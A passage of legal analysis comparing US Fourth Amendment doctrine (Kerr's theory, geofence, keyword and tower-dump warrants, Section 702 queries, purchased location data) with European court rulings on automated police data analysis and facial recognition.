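Kerr's rule depends on a person seeing something. *Data Mining, Dog Sniffs, and the Fourth Amendment* (2014), a note in the Harvard Law Review, describes a hypothetical program that checks all the personal data available to the government. The program flags someone who has bought fertilizer and a large truck and emailed an address in Lebanon. An agent then retrieves the person's bank records, purchases, browsing and contacts, and learns that the person is a farmer who had asked an uncle for advice.

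Kerr's rule can handle that example because the agent saw the flag, which revealed something about the farmer. The rule is harder to apply if no agent looks and a program adds the farmer to a watch list, delays a payment or requests more records on its own. Kerr could answer that whoever later sees the farmer's name on the list learns the result of the scan, and that the Fourth Amendment separately restricts arrests and seizures. Neither answer covers a decision that harms someone but is not a seizure, if no official learns why the program made it.

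The rule also depends on courts finding out what the software did. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a critical review of Kerr's book on digital searches, describes the arrest of a man named Reid. A Louisiana detective had used facial recognition to identify him in video footage, but told the judge who signed the arrest warrant only that he had "a credible source." The judge therefore did not know to ask what the police had searched for. Reid spent six days in a Georgia jail before the police realized they had the wrong man.

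A match can also be wrong, which weakens the comparison with a key and a lock. Google aimed for only a 68 percent chance that a phone was within the radius it reported around each location. In a murder case in Arizona, geofence data pointed to Jorge Molina because his stepfather was carrying an old phone still logged in to Molina's accounts. Molina spent six days in jail and lost his job. The filter returned Molina's data, so Kerr would agree that the police had searched it. The example matters more for probable cause, since it shows how little a match may prove.

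### What an empty result reveals

Kerr argues that learning a phone was outside a particular circle "reveals nothing of special interest." A calculation for Google's database supports him. If every account was equally likely to be among the 19, learning that one phone was not among them would provide about 0.00000005 bits of information, compared with almost 25 bits for learning that it was. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.

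The argument fails for small groups. If police scan the phones of a union's 30 members and find that 29 attended a meeting, they also learn which member did not. They could also search for absences directly, such as which employees of an agency were not at home on a certain night. Sometimes police are looking for an empty result, because a house with no phones in it probably has nobody home.

Kerr's test can handle these cases because he counts information that a result reveals implicitly. But a judge then needs to know whose records are in the database as well as how the filter is set. A smaller database may make the search more intrusive, which is the opposite of what *Smith* suggests.

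The *Chatrie* majority drew on both ideas. Kagan relied on the "all-encompassing database" to explain why two hours of data did not make the intrusion small. But when she described what a warrant must specify, she wrote that courts typically look at the area and period covered, and she cited Kerr's brief in that passage. The Fourth Circuit could therefore decide that the size of the database helps show that police have searched, while the filter setting determines how far the search extends. Kerr had hoped for a clearer answer. Before the argument, he wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy that resolving the disagreement over large databases would be one of the easier ways to decide the case.

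Other scholars would set different limits. Ferguson (2024), in *Digital Rummaging*, would judge digital searches by how far police rummage through personal data, and argues that the usual tests focus on the wrong questions. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) is more favorable to scanning, but only if the software withholds irrelevant details and reports a person only after reaching a high level of confidence, such as probable cause. Chatrie's warrant would have failed the confidence requirement because, even if the robber's phone was certainly among the 19, each phone had on average about a 5 percent chance of being his. To meet it, Google would have had to look for a track that matched the robber's known movements and report only that one.

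### Who searched for these words?

With a reverse keyword warrant, police ask a company such as Google who has searched for particular words. In August 2020, arsonists set fire to a house in Denver and killed five members of a Senegalese family. Police suspected the killers had looked up the address, so they asked Google which accounts had searched for any of nine forms of it in the 15 days before the fire. Google returned 61 searches from eight accounts, five of them in Colorado. The results led police to three teenagers, including Gavin Seymour.

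In *People v. Seymour* (2023), the Colorado Supreme Court held that the state constitution protected Seymour's privacy in his search history and that the police had seized the history by copying it. The court found the warrant specific enough. That fits a focus on the filter setting, since the warrant listed the search terms and dates. The court assumed that the police lacked probable cause to suspect Seymour in particular, but admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception. Justice Monica Márquez dissented, objecting to a search through the private histories of so many people whom nobody suspected.

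The Colorado justices wrote that their good-faith ruling neither condoned nor condemned reverse warrants in future cases, although *Fifth Circuit Rules that Geofence Warrants Are Inherently Unconstitutional* (2024), from the privacy group EPIC, lists Colorado among the courts that condoned them.

Pennsylvania's highest court gave less protection. According to Criminal Legal News' *Pennsylvania Supreme Court Opinion Announcing the Judgment of the Court*, police investigating a sexual assault thought the attacker had researched the victim online, because her house was remote and hidden from the road and he had come while her husband was at work. They got a warrant for every Google search for her name or address in the week before the assault. More than a year later, Google reported two searches for her address, made hours before the attack, and police traced them to John Kurtz's home. Juries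 convicted him of that assault and several others.

In the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), Justice David Wecht concluded that people who make ordinary, unprotected internet searches cannot expect privacy in the records. Bloomberg Law's *Pennsylvania Allows Warrantless Use of Google Searches on Person* (2025) reports that the ruling covered both the federal and state constitutions. Wecht announced the judgment, which left Kurtz's convictions in place, but no majority joined his reasoning, and this limits its value as precedent. Justice Christine Donohue dissented, arguing that people who use a search engine do have a reasonable expectation of privacy.

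In *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, a brief for digital rights and defense lawyers' groups, Mishkin, Crocker and Lynch (2024) had argued that a keyword warrant searches the private data of billions of users. That is the Fifth Circuit's measure applied to search terms. Under Wecht's reasoning, the number of users scanned doesn't matter, because none of them has a privacy interest to invade.

*Chatrie* has weakened that reasoning because it protects data that people create through ordinary phone use, and looking something up is one of the most ordinary uses of a phone. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), a law firm's analysis, predicts that courts will be more likely to protect data that reveals more about a user's activities. But *Chatrie*'s holding covers only location data, so a Pennsylvania court could still follow Wecht until a higher court extends it.

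Keyword warrants also give the best reason to measure a search by its filter setting rather than by the size of the database. A request for people who looked up one family's address and a request for everyone in a state who looked up abortion pills would run through the same records. The two are alike under the Fifth Circuit's measure, even though the second would expose the medical concerns of thousands of people. A judge may not know in advance how many people have searched for a term, but Google could report the number of matching accounts before releasing anything about them. The judge could then decide whether to let the request continue.

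### Tower dumps

In *United States v. Sealed*, federal prosecutors in Mississippi sought warrants for tower dumps, the lists of phones that connected to an antenna, from four phone companies. The lists would cover nine places where the prosecutors suspected a violent street gang of committing crimes, for periods of ten minutes to an hour. The prosecutors also asked for information about all communications made through those towers at those times. Magistrate Judge Andrew Harris refused the warrants in February 2025 because of *Smith*, which binds courts in Mississippi. The government asked a district judge to review the decision.

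Two months later, Judge Miranda Du of the federal court in Nevada ruled in *United States v. Spurlock*, a drug and murder-for-hire prosecution. Police had used a warrant to obtain a tower dump covering 1,686 phones. Du held that the dump was a search and that the warrant was a general warrant. She still admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception, partly because no court in the Ninth Circuit appeared to have reached that conclusion before.

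| Case | Records scanned | Returned | Ruling on the warrant | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Smith* (2024) | 592 million accounts | 3 devices | General warrant | Admitted in good faith |
| *Seymour* (2023) | Google search records | 61 searches from 8 accounts | Specific enough; probable cause assumed missing | Admitted in good faith |
| *Kurtz* (2025) | Google search records | 2 searches | No protected privacy in the searches | Admitted |
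| Mississippi tower dumps (2025) | None, because the judge refused | None | General warrants, following *Smith* | None obtained |
| *Spurlock* (2025) | Phone company records | 1,686 phones | General warrant | Admitted in good faith |

The Lake Cormorant geofence scanned a far larger database than the Nevada tower dump could have, but it exposed only three people to investigators, while the tower dump exposed 1,686. Because Kerr's approach measures a search by what investigators see, it gives more reason for concern about tower dumps than about many geofences. His proposed safeguard would also matter more for tower dumps, because almost everyone on a tower list is a bystander. He would have police collect the data for a narrow place and time in one step, then restrict how they use information about bystanders.

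A better filter could remove most bystanders before the police saw any data. The Mississippi prosecutors were investigating nine crimes that they attributed to one gang, so the phones of interest were those that appeared at several of the scenes. Suppose each tower list held 1,500 phones, drawn at random from 400,000 in the area. The nine lists would have 13,500 entries, but only about 200 phones would appear on two or more lists by chance, and about two would appear on three or more. People who live or work near several of the towers would raise those counts. Each phone company could compare the lists itself and release only the phone numbers that repeat. Under Kerr's measure, that would be a much smaller search than handing over all nine lists. Under *Smith*, it would apparently still be a general warrant, so police in the Fifth Circuit would have no legal reason to narrow their request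 this way.

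## Querying data the government already holds or buys

In the geofence and tower-dump cases, police had to ask a company for the data, so judges could require a warrant for the request. Officers can search a government database without making such a request, and an agency can buy records from any willing seller. Courts have only begun to decide whether looking up a name in data the government already has can itself be a search.

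### The evidence locker and the database

Police who have lawfully obtained something may generally look at it again without a new warrant. For example, an officer can go back through a box of crime-scene evidence months later. The Second Circuit accepted that rule in *United States v. Agron Hasbajrami* (2019). The rule suits a box or a file drawer because somebody had a reason to collect each item, and the contents usually come from one investigation.

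A database of millions of people's messages differs from a locker because most of the people in it were never suspects, and their messages may never have been read. Software can also retrieve everything in the database about someone who first interested the police only that day. The Supreme Court had already limited the locker rule in *Riley*, which required police to get a warrant to search a phone they lawfully held.

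### How Americans' messages get in

The most disputed database of this kind holds messages collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Since 2008, Section 702 has let intelligence agencies obtain the messages of foreigners abroad from US communications companies without a separate court order for each person. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certify the kinds of intelligence to be collected and submit rules for choosing targets, handling the data and querying it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the certification and the rules but not the individual targets.

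Analysts then select email addresses and phone numbers, and the companies must hand over the communications. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) estimates 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 268,590 in 2023.

Agencies may not target US persons, a term that covers citizens, permanent residents and some organizations. But agencies also get the messages that Americans send to targets, which officials call incidental collection. Analysts also make mistakes. In Hasbajrami's case, the National Security Agency (NSA) wrongly decided that an account belonged to a foreigner and collected from it for about two weeks. Messages to or from Hasbajrami stayed in its databases, and the agency did not find them until 2014.

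An analyst queries the data by entering a name, phone number or email address, and the software returns the messages that match. The analyst must have a specific factual basis for expecting the query to retrieve foreign intelligence. ODNI stresses that a query collects no new data and can clear people. For example, an empty result may show that a traveler who shares a terrorist's name is someone else.

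### Agron Hasbajrami's emails

Federal agents arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a U.S. permanent resident, on September 6, 2011, as he tried to board a flight to Turkey. He had been emailing a foreigner about joining a terrorist organization in Pakistan, believing the foreigner was linked to it. Hasbajrami asked his lawyer whether warrantless wiretaps had played a part in the case, and the lawyer said they had not. Hasbajrami pleaded guilty and received 180 months in prison.

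In February 2014 the government disclosed that some of its evidence had come from Section 702 surveillance. Judge John Gleeson let Hasbajrami withdraw his plea but refused to exclude the evidence. He agreed with the government that it would be perverse to let analysts read everything they had lawfully collected but not search it for particular messages. Hasbajrami pleaded guilty again and appealed.

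Gleeson's argument works if analysts could read everything. A federal oversight board had estimated that the program collected nearly 250 million emails a year by 2011. Someone who read one a minute for 2,000 hours a year would get through 120,000, so reading them all would take more than 2,000 people working full time. Most Americans whose messages were in the database were protected mainly because nobody had time to read them, and a query removes that protection from anyone the analyst names.

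On appeal, Judge Gerard Lynch wrote that the collection was lawful, even when it picked up Americans' messages. He also accepted that agencies may report a crime they come across while following a foreign target, much as an officer may seize evidence in plain view. But he held that querying the stored messages was "a separate Fourth Amendment event" that had to be reasonable in its own right. Otherwise the FBI could look through years of someone's correspondence just to see whether any of it was incriminating. He was not persuaded by a federal trial judge's 2014 ruling in Oregon that such queries were not separate searches.

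Lynch also thought it mattered who was querying which database. The FBI might reasonably reread messages the NSA had given it as evidence of a crime, much as it might revisit an evidence locker. Searching the NSA's much larger archive would raise different concerns. ODNI reports that each agency may query only its own holdings, and that the FBI receives data only on targets relevant to its full national security investigations, about 3 percent of all targets in 2025. This is a meaningful limit, but the FBI's share still covers more than 10,000 targets and everyone who wrote to them.

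The Second Circuit had too little information from the government to decide whether the queries about Hasbajrami were reasonable, so it sent the case back to the trial court. In December 2024, trial judge LaShann DeArcy Hall ruled that the FBI had violated the Fourth Amendment. The declassified opinion, *U.S. v. Hasbajrami* (2025), became public the following month. Just Security's *Court Says Warrant Needed for U.S. Person Queries* describes it as the first ruling to require a warrant, or an exception to the warrant requirement, for these queries.

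DeArcy Hall worried that police could otherwise build up a store of messages to be "searched on demand without limitation," as EPIC reported. She said it would be "paradoxical" to allow warrantless searches of the information Section 702 is designed to avoid collecting (The Intercept, 2025). The investigation had lasted months, so she saw no reason why agents could not have asked for a warrant. She still admitted the evidence because the agents had relied in good faith on their understanding of the law.

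A better reason than the paradox is that no judge had considered whether there were grounds to read Hasbajrami's mail when the government first obtained it. The surveillance court had approved procedures for targeting other people. Her paradox argument is weaker because Congress knew that the program would pick up Americans' messages and, as Just Security notes, has let agencies search them without a warrant in almost all cases.

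Her ruling is also narrow. According to the blog post *E.D.N.Y.: Sec. 702 FISA searches require a warrant for U.S. persons*, she agreed with Hasbajrami "at least as applied in this case." The Second Circuit heard a second appeal on April 28, 2026. In a supporting brief, the ACLU (2026) argued that such queries presumptively require a warrant and that no foreign intelligence exception excuses the dozens of queries agents ran in 2011. No decision had been reported by early December.

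### What the FBI's numbers count

Congress tightened the rules in April 2024 but did not require a warrant, after an amendment to add one failed in the House, 212 to 212. FBI staff must now write a justification and get a supervisor's or lawyer's approval before they search with a term that identifies an American. They must also opt in to searching Section 702 data, which FBI systems once included by default. The Justice Department must audit every such query within 180 days.

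The law also bars the FBI from querying the data solely for evidence of a crime, except to address a threat to life or of serious injury, or to find material that must be given to the other side in litigation.

| Reporting year | FBI queries using terms for US persons |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

*FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet, reports that the FBI's U.S. person queries of Section 702 data have fallen 94 percent since 2022. ODNI counted as many as 3.4 million for 2021, but the older method included repeated queries, and more than half concerned one investigation into attacks on critical infrastructure.

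Even the newer figures count distinct search terms rather than the people the FBI looked up, so one person with a passport number, a phone and several email addresses might account for ten terms. If FBI agents run 50 queries as a batch and one concerns an American, the figures include all 50.

ODNI attributes the lower numbers to technical and policy controls and to caution among staff. The default setting probably matters more than it sounds, because when a system includes intercepted messages unless the user removes them, an agent can search an American's mail without deciding to. No court ordered the change to the default, and it may have prevented more searches than *Hasbajrami* has.

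The FBI ran 1,081 queries to meet litigation duties in 2025, up from 113, and staff opened results from 245 of them. On Lynch's reasoning, the other 836 still had to be reasonable, because the Fourth Amendment regulates the query itself.

A warrant requirement would be a heavier burden than it appears from these numbers. The surveillance court issued 278 orders based on probable cause in 2025, so a separate warrant for each of the FBI's 7,413 terms would mean nearly 27 times as many. One warrant could cover all of a person's terms, which would reduce the number needed. The FBI also estimated that it used 786 terms mainly to protect the person searched for, such as a possible victim of a cyberattack, and agents could often ask that person for consent. The harder cases are those where agents want to find out whether someone is connected to a foreign target, since they may not have probable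 cause until they have searched.

The safeguards also depend on someone entering a search term. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* compares a query to using an internet search engine. Patel (2026) argues in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that using large language models in this surveillance erodes the rules that protect Americans. For example, an analyst could ask a model to summarize a foreign target's contacts and learn about the Americans among them without typing any of their names.

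### A lapsed law that still operates

The House refused to extend Section 702 on June 11, 2026, and the law lapsed the next day. Collection continued because the surveillance court had approved a year of it in March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders stay in force, and companies must comply with them, until they expire. After that, the government would generally need an individual order, based on probable cause, for each target.

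In November, the Attorney General and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA asked Congress to restore FISA Section 702, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that two Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, were pushing for renewal before the new Congress meets. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, expected the incoming Democratic majority to reform the program instead. As of November 18, it was unsettled whether the annual defense bill would include an extension.

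Members of Congress would be voting without the full record being public. In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026) accuses the administration of breaking the law by withholding a ruling that criticized its use of Section 702.

### Whether unread data has been collected

Intelligence rules have differed on whether the government has "collected" a message that sits in a database unread. The Defense Department's 1982 rules counted information as collected only once an employee had received it for use, and electronic data only once it had been processed into intelligible form. Under that definition, the government could store many intercepted calls without collecting them. An NSA directive tied collection to the deliberate selection of communications for later processing.

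The definition of "collection" became a public issue in 2013. James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, had told a Senate committee that the NSA did not wittingly collect data on millions of Americans. When the press revealed that the agency was gathering their phone records in bulk, Clapper compared collection to taking a book off a library shelf, opening it and reading it.

The Defense Department dropped this approach in 2016. Its current manual treats information as collected when an intelligence component receives it, whether or not it is kept. The exceptions include data that only passes through a computer momentarily. ODNI likewise calls Section 702 data "collected" before anyone has assessed what it contains.

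The change matters because an agency needs authority before the data arrives if the rules apply on receipt, but can collect first and justify it later if they apply only when a person reads the data. The older idea resembles Kerr's view that a search extends only to what people can observe, although he was interpreting the Fourth Amendment, not an agency manual. Lynch's opinion falls between the two, because he examined the interception and the query but gave storage "little significance in its own right."

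### Buying what a warrant would otherwise require

Many phone apps record where their users go, and data brokers buy and combine those records for customers that include advertisers and government agencies. In 2022 the Associated Press reported on Fog Reveal, a service that some police departments used for as little as $7,500 a year. Officers could search its records from about 250 million devices by place to see which devices had been there. This is close to a geofence search, but it involves neither Google's three steps nor a magistrate.

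In a January 2021 memo to Senator Ron Wyden's office, the Defense Intelligence Agency said it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy or use commercially available data. Its staff had received permission five times in two and a half years to query Americans' location data.

The best support for that position is *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), where the Supreme Court held that a detective had not searched or seized anything by buying magazines in an adult bookstore. The government may generally buy what a shop offers to the public. But a broker, unlike the bookstore, sells records of other people's movements rather than its own magazines. Federal law bars phone and email companies from voluntarily giving the government customer records in most circumstances, but the ban usually doesn't cover brokers, so the same information can lose its legal protection once a broker has it.

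In a January 2022 report, which ODNI published in June 2023, a panel of advisers to the Director of National Intelligence found that commercial data now covers nearly everyone and includes sensitive details that agencies could once have obtained only through targeted collection, if at all. The data could identify every person who attended a protest. The advisers recommended that agencies catalog what they buy, which suggests there had been little oversight. In 2024, ODNI adopted a policy that added controls for sensitive data but did not require a warrant.

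The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. Montana enacted its own restriction on such purchases in 2025.

### Purchases after *Chatrie*

*Chatrie* weakens one part of the government's position, the argument that people who let an app record their location give up their privacy in that data under the third-party doctrine. The majority rejected this argument for Google's users, and it is hard to see why a weather app's users would have given up more.

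The other part survives, because police in *Chatrie* compelled Google to produce the data. Kagan's footnote concerned what police could *demand*, and a broker can refuse to sell. If a company gathers records for its own business and then sells them, the government can argue that it has not searched anyone. Under Easterbrook's reasoning in *Blocker*, users also consented when they accepted terms that allowed sharing.

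Defendants could answer that the broker is searching for the government. When an officer specifies a place and an hour and the broker's software returns the phones, the broker does what Google did, but for money instead of under a warrant. This argument is stronger when an agency orders a search to its own specification than when it buys a standard file that advertisers also receive. However, under the tests for whether a private party acts as a government agent, the broker's profit motive could count as a private motive even if the government is the one paying.

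*United States v. Kyle*, the Oklahoma license-plate case, comes close to a ruling on this question. Judge Hill found that a deputy conducted a search when he looked up Melisa Kyle's car in Flock's database, even though he compelled nobody to hand over the data. The comparison with buying data from a broker is imperfect, because police agencies supply much of the data on Flock's network, while a broker's records come from apps.

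Courts could use Lynch's approach to regulate purchased data even if buying it is not a search. An agency that looks up one person in a broker's file on millions of phones is doing much the same thing as an FBI agent querying Section 702 messages. But Hasbajrami had a recognized privacy interest in his emails, and a court must find a similar interest in the purchased records before a query can invade it. *Chatrie* makes that interest easier to find in phone location records, but a defendant would still have to persuade a court to extend the ruling to shopping or browsing records.

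## How European courts treat machine reading

European courts usually accept that software reading personal data interferes with a right, and they mostly consider how serious the interference is and whether the law limits it well enough at each stage. An American defendant who objects to a database query, by contrast, must first show that the query was a search.

### What counts as an interference

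Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, protects private life and correspondence. An official act that restricts this protection, called an interference, is lawful only if it rests on rules clear enough for people to foresee how officials will use them, serves a listed aim such as preventing crime, and is necessary in a democratic society. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg interprets the Convention. The European Union has a separate charter of rights and its own Court of Justice in Luxembourg. German judges also apply a constitutional right to "informational self-determination," which lets people control how others use data about them.

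All these courts test for proportionality. The measure must be able to achieve its purpose, there must be no milder measure that would work equally well, and the intrusion must not be out of proportion to the purpose.

Under this method, a judge can find an interference without stopping the police. In the United States, police ordinarily need a warrant to conduct a search, whereas in Europe an interference needs a justification, which may be modest if the interference is slight. But people's protection is harder to predict under the European method than under a warrant rule, because it depends on how judges weigh the two sides.

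### The license plate that matched nothing

In 2008 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down plate-reading laws in two states, partly because their vague wording would have let police collect travel patterns over a wide area with little effort. But the judges accepted that police did not interfere with a driver's rights if the software found no match and deleted the plate at once. That is close to Kerr's view that a search occurs only when a person observes the information.

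The court changed its mind ten years later in a case from Bavaria. Police there used hidden readers to record each passing plate with the place, time and direction of travel, and compared it with lists of wanted vehicles and people. The system automatically deleted records that matched nothing, and an officer checked the picture for each match and deleted false ones by hand. A man with homes in Bavaria and Austria asked the courts to stop the police from reading his plates. Germany's highest administrative court ruled against him because his plate was on no list and so could never produce a true match.

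The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018) overturned that ruling and held that recording a plate and comparing it with a list are two separate interferences, even without a match. The judges still saw no interference when a system picks up data by accident and deletes it before any official takes an interest. But Bavaria's police needed to read even the plates that matched nothing, because they could find a wanted car only by checking every car. Each driver could "only continue their journey unhindered" if the police had nothing on file. The judges distinguished this from speed cameras, which record a plate only after the driver has broken the law.

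The court reasoned that automation greatly expands what the police can do, since no officer could check everyone. This was its answer to the objection that the scan leaves an innocent driver no worse off than passing an officer who has a list of stolen cars. American judges in the plate-reader cases have mostly asked how much of a person's movements the pictures reveal, and on that test a plate deleted within seconds would hardly count.

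The court found an interference but allowed plate reading in Bavaria to continue under conditions. It considered the interference less serious because plates are public, identify people only indirectly and disappear within seconds, but more serious because the reading was covert and could affect anyone, including people who had given no cause for suspicion. It therefore required each operation to have an objective reason, a purpose of at least considerable weight, a limited area and a list of plates suited to the purpose, and it required police to document their reasons. Parts of the Bavarian law failed these tests, but the court let most of them stay in force until the end of 2019 so that lawmakers could amend them.

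### Interference that grows from stage to stage

The European Court of Human Rights applied similar reasoning to intercepted messages in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021). Journalists and civil liberties groups brought the case after Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed in 2013 that British intelligence was tapping cables that carried internet traffic.

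The court's Grand Chamber, its largest panel, divided bulk interception into four stages. Software first captures traffic and discards some of it. It then searches what remains using selectors, such as email addresses. Analysts read some of the results, and finally the agency keeps, uses or shares what they found. The judges held that privacy rights apply at every stage. They did not consider the first stage especially intrusive, but found that the interference becomes more serious as the process continues.

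The judges therefore required an assessment of necessity at each stage, independent approval at the outset and independent review afterwards. The British system failed because a government minister, not an independent body, approved the warrants, because applications did not state the categories of selectors, and because analysts did not need prior internal approval to use selectors linked to an identifiable person. The judges also found too little protection for journalists' confidential material. But they accepted bulk interception in principle and left governments wide discretion over whether to use it.

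Judge Lynch separated the stages in a similar way in *Hasbajrami*. The trial judge later required a warrant for queries, whereas the Strasbourg court required only internal approval of selectors tied to a person. The FBI's current rules already require such approval, so the American system might meet that Strasbourg requirement but not the trial judge's.

### Why a new link is a new interference

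The German states of Hesse and Hamburg passed nearly identical laws that let police analyze stored data to prevent serious crimes. Police in Hesse ran hessenDATA, a platform using software from the American company Palantir, thousands of times a year to search databases that had previously been separate. Hamburg never used its law. The Federal Constitutional Court found these powers unconstitutional in a judgment summarized in its *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023).

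The judges held that analyzing data needs its own justification, even when police have already collected it. One reason they gave was that information collected for one purpose may not simply be used for another. If police want to reuse it for a different purpose, the new investigation must generally be important enough to have justified collecting comparable data.

Second, analysis can produce new knowledge. Suppose one file lists a man as a witness to a burglary, another contains the plate of a car he borrowed, and a third records a call he received from a suspect. Software that connects the three may identify him as the suspect's associate, although no officer had made that connection. The judges accepted that police have always used old information as a lead, but thought software went further because it can process large amounts of complex data, fill gaps with assumptions about a person's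 relationships and come close to producing a full profile. If the assumptions are wrong, the police may start investigating someone who has done nothing.

The United States Supreme Court justices who dissented in *Kyllo* thought that drawing an inference from open facts was not a search. The German judges looked at the effect on the person, who is worse off once a software link leads police to suspect them than when the three facts sat in separate files. This approach avoids the main difficulty with the mosaic theory, because a court does not have to decide how many records add up to a search. It must still decide how intrusive a particular kind of analysis is. The judges' criteria were the type and amount of data, the methods, the risk of error and discrimination, and how hard it is to retrace how the software reached its result.

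| What the law lets the software do | When police may use it |
|---|---|
| Intrude seriously, for instance by analyzing unlimited data with unrestricted methods | When specific facts point to a danger to life, physical safety, liberty or something equally important |
| Intrude less seriously | When such facts point to a danger to interests of considerable weight, or on weaker grounds if the interests are exceptionally weighty |
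| Reveal no more than police could realistically find by hand, only faster | When the use respects the purposes for which police collected the data |

The rule in the last row gives legal force to the assumption that the slowness of police work protects people, which American judges have mostly made in passing. The rule could be difficult to apply, because what police could realistically find by hand depends on how many officers they assign, and a large enough team could find almost anything.

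The two laws fell into the first row because they set almost no limits on data or methods. Their wording would have allowed self-learning systems and predictions of how dangerous a person was. The states objected that no technology for unlimited analysis yet existed, but the judges assessed what the laws permitted. The federal judge in Norfolk, by contrast, assessed the city's cameras only as they existed at the time. The German approach sets rules before the technology arrives, but judges may have to consider uses that never happen.

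Hamburg's provision became void at once. Hesse's could remain in force until September 30, 2023, under conditions the court set. Police needed specific facts suggesting that someone had committed a particularly serious crime and that similar crimes would follow, and they had to explain each use in writing. They could not include data from wiretaps, home surveillance or undercover officers in the analysis.

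### What German lawmakers did next

*Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026) describes a wave of legislation after the 2023 ruling. Hesse and Hamburg revised their laws, and other states and the federal government started work on their own. As in almost three dozen earlier rulings on police and intelligence data, the judges had asked for better rules. They had not banned the software. The civil rights group GFF, which brought the 2023 case, has two more complaints pending, against Bavaria's rules and Hesse's new ones.

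The judgment gave lawmakers detailed advice on making analysis less intrusive, above all by choosing which data to include. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why lawmakers have used that advice so little. One explanation is that the judgment lets lawmakers choose between narrow software with a low threshold for use and broad software with a high one. Police may prefer the broad software if they expect to meet its threshold often enough.

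Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that the interference begins earlier, when police merge their files into one permanent pool. The pool includes victims, witnesses and bystanders, and the laws set no time limit or threshold for storing their data. He considers the laws unconstitutional for that reason alone. The Federal Constitutional Court's October 2024 ruling, *Certain powers of the Federal Criminal Police Office for data collection* (2024), gives him some support because it struck down part of the federal police's power to retain data. An American defendant would find this argument almost impossible to make, since officials may usually keep and organize what they lawfully hold.

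A federal government draft would also let criminal investigators use automated analysis and search for people by their biometric data. Brüning (2026), in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, criticizes the draft for setting low thresholds and not requiring a judge's order. She also warns that software such as Palantir's will increasingly help decide which patterns look suspicious. The 2023 thresholds do not apply directly to this draft, because they concern preventing future harm, while criminal investigators look into past crimes.

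The German parliament passed a new Federal Police Act on September 25, 2026, after a vote in July had gone wrong (Rhein-Zeitung, *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei*, 2026). The July version included live facial recognition and the use of AI (taz, *Bundestag beschließt Live-Gesichtserkennung*, 2026). The Constitutional Court has not ruled on police facial recognition. *Facial recognition technologies in the public sector* suggests using the court's 2018 licence plate ruling as a guide. That ruling points towards stricter limits for facial recognition, because the judges treated plates as less sensitive than faces.

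### Screening every air passenger

In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice went beyond thresholds and ruled out one kind of software. A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send passenger records, including itineraries, contact details and payment information, to national police units. Software checks every passenger against databases and against criteria meant to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human rights group challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive.

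The judges called the interference undeniably serious because the system screens everyone who flies, continuously and without suspicion. They still upheld the directive by reading it narrowly. Police may compare passengers only with databases of people or objects that are wanted or under an alert. Countries may screen all flights within the EU only when they face a real terrorist threat. Otherwise, they must select particular routes. After six months, police may keep only the records of passengers who show some objective sign of risk.

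Because the directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, the judges held that it forbids self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. They also gave a broader reason, that a passenger cannot effectively challenge a result in court if nobody can understand why the program selected them. The criteria must also take account of facts that point towards innocence.

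The ruling leaves some doubt about whether police may use a model that learns from past data but stays fixed once in use. Such a model might comply, because it does not change its own criteria and a person could review it before use. But if nobody can explain its results, it has the same defect that troubled the judges, and their reasoning fits better with prohibiting it. The German court, by contrast, treated self-learning software as a reason for a stricter threshold.

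Human review is also mandatory because the software is often wrong. According to the European Commission, at least five in six of the people it identified in 2018 and 2019 turned out to be false matches when a person checked. The judges required clear rules for these checks and told authorities to prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the software's. Under Kerr's test, this safeguard would enlarge the search, because a person then looks at passenger records that only software had read. The European judges accepted this additional human access to protect people from the consequences of a wrong match.

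EU lawmakers have since added rules for the software itself. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, notes that police analysis tools will regularly count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Since February 2025, the Act has also barred police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for listed purposes such as finding a kidnapping victim or a suspect in a serious crime. Even then, police generally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority.

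### Live facial recognition in Britain

Britain has left the EU, so its police need not follow the AI Act, but the European Convention on Human Rights still applies. South Wales Police scanned the faces of shoppers and protesters in Cardiff, compared them with a watchlist, and immediately deleted the data of anyone who did not match. Ed Bridges, a campaigner who had been present twice, sued. Judges accepted that even a momentary scan interfered with his private life. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled in his favor because the rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on watchlists and where to use the cameras. The police had also failed to check whether the software was biased by race or sex.

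The judges still considered the scans themselves proportionate. They reasoned that a negligible effect on one person does not become more serious because many others experience it too. By contrast, the German court had treated an interference as more serious when it affected more people, and the Fifth Circuit had condemned geofence warrants largely because Google checked so many accounts.

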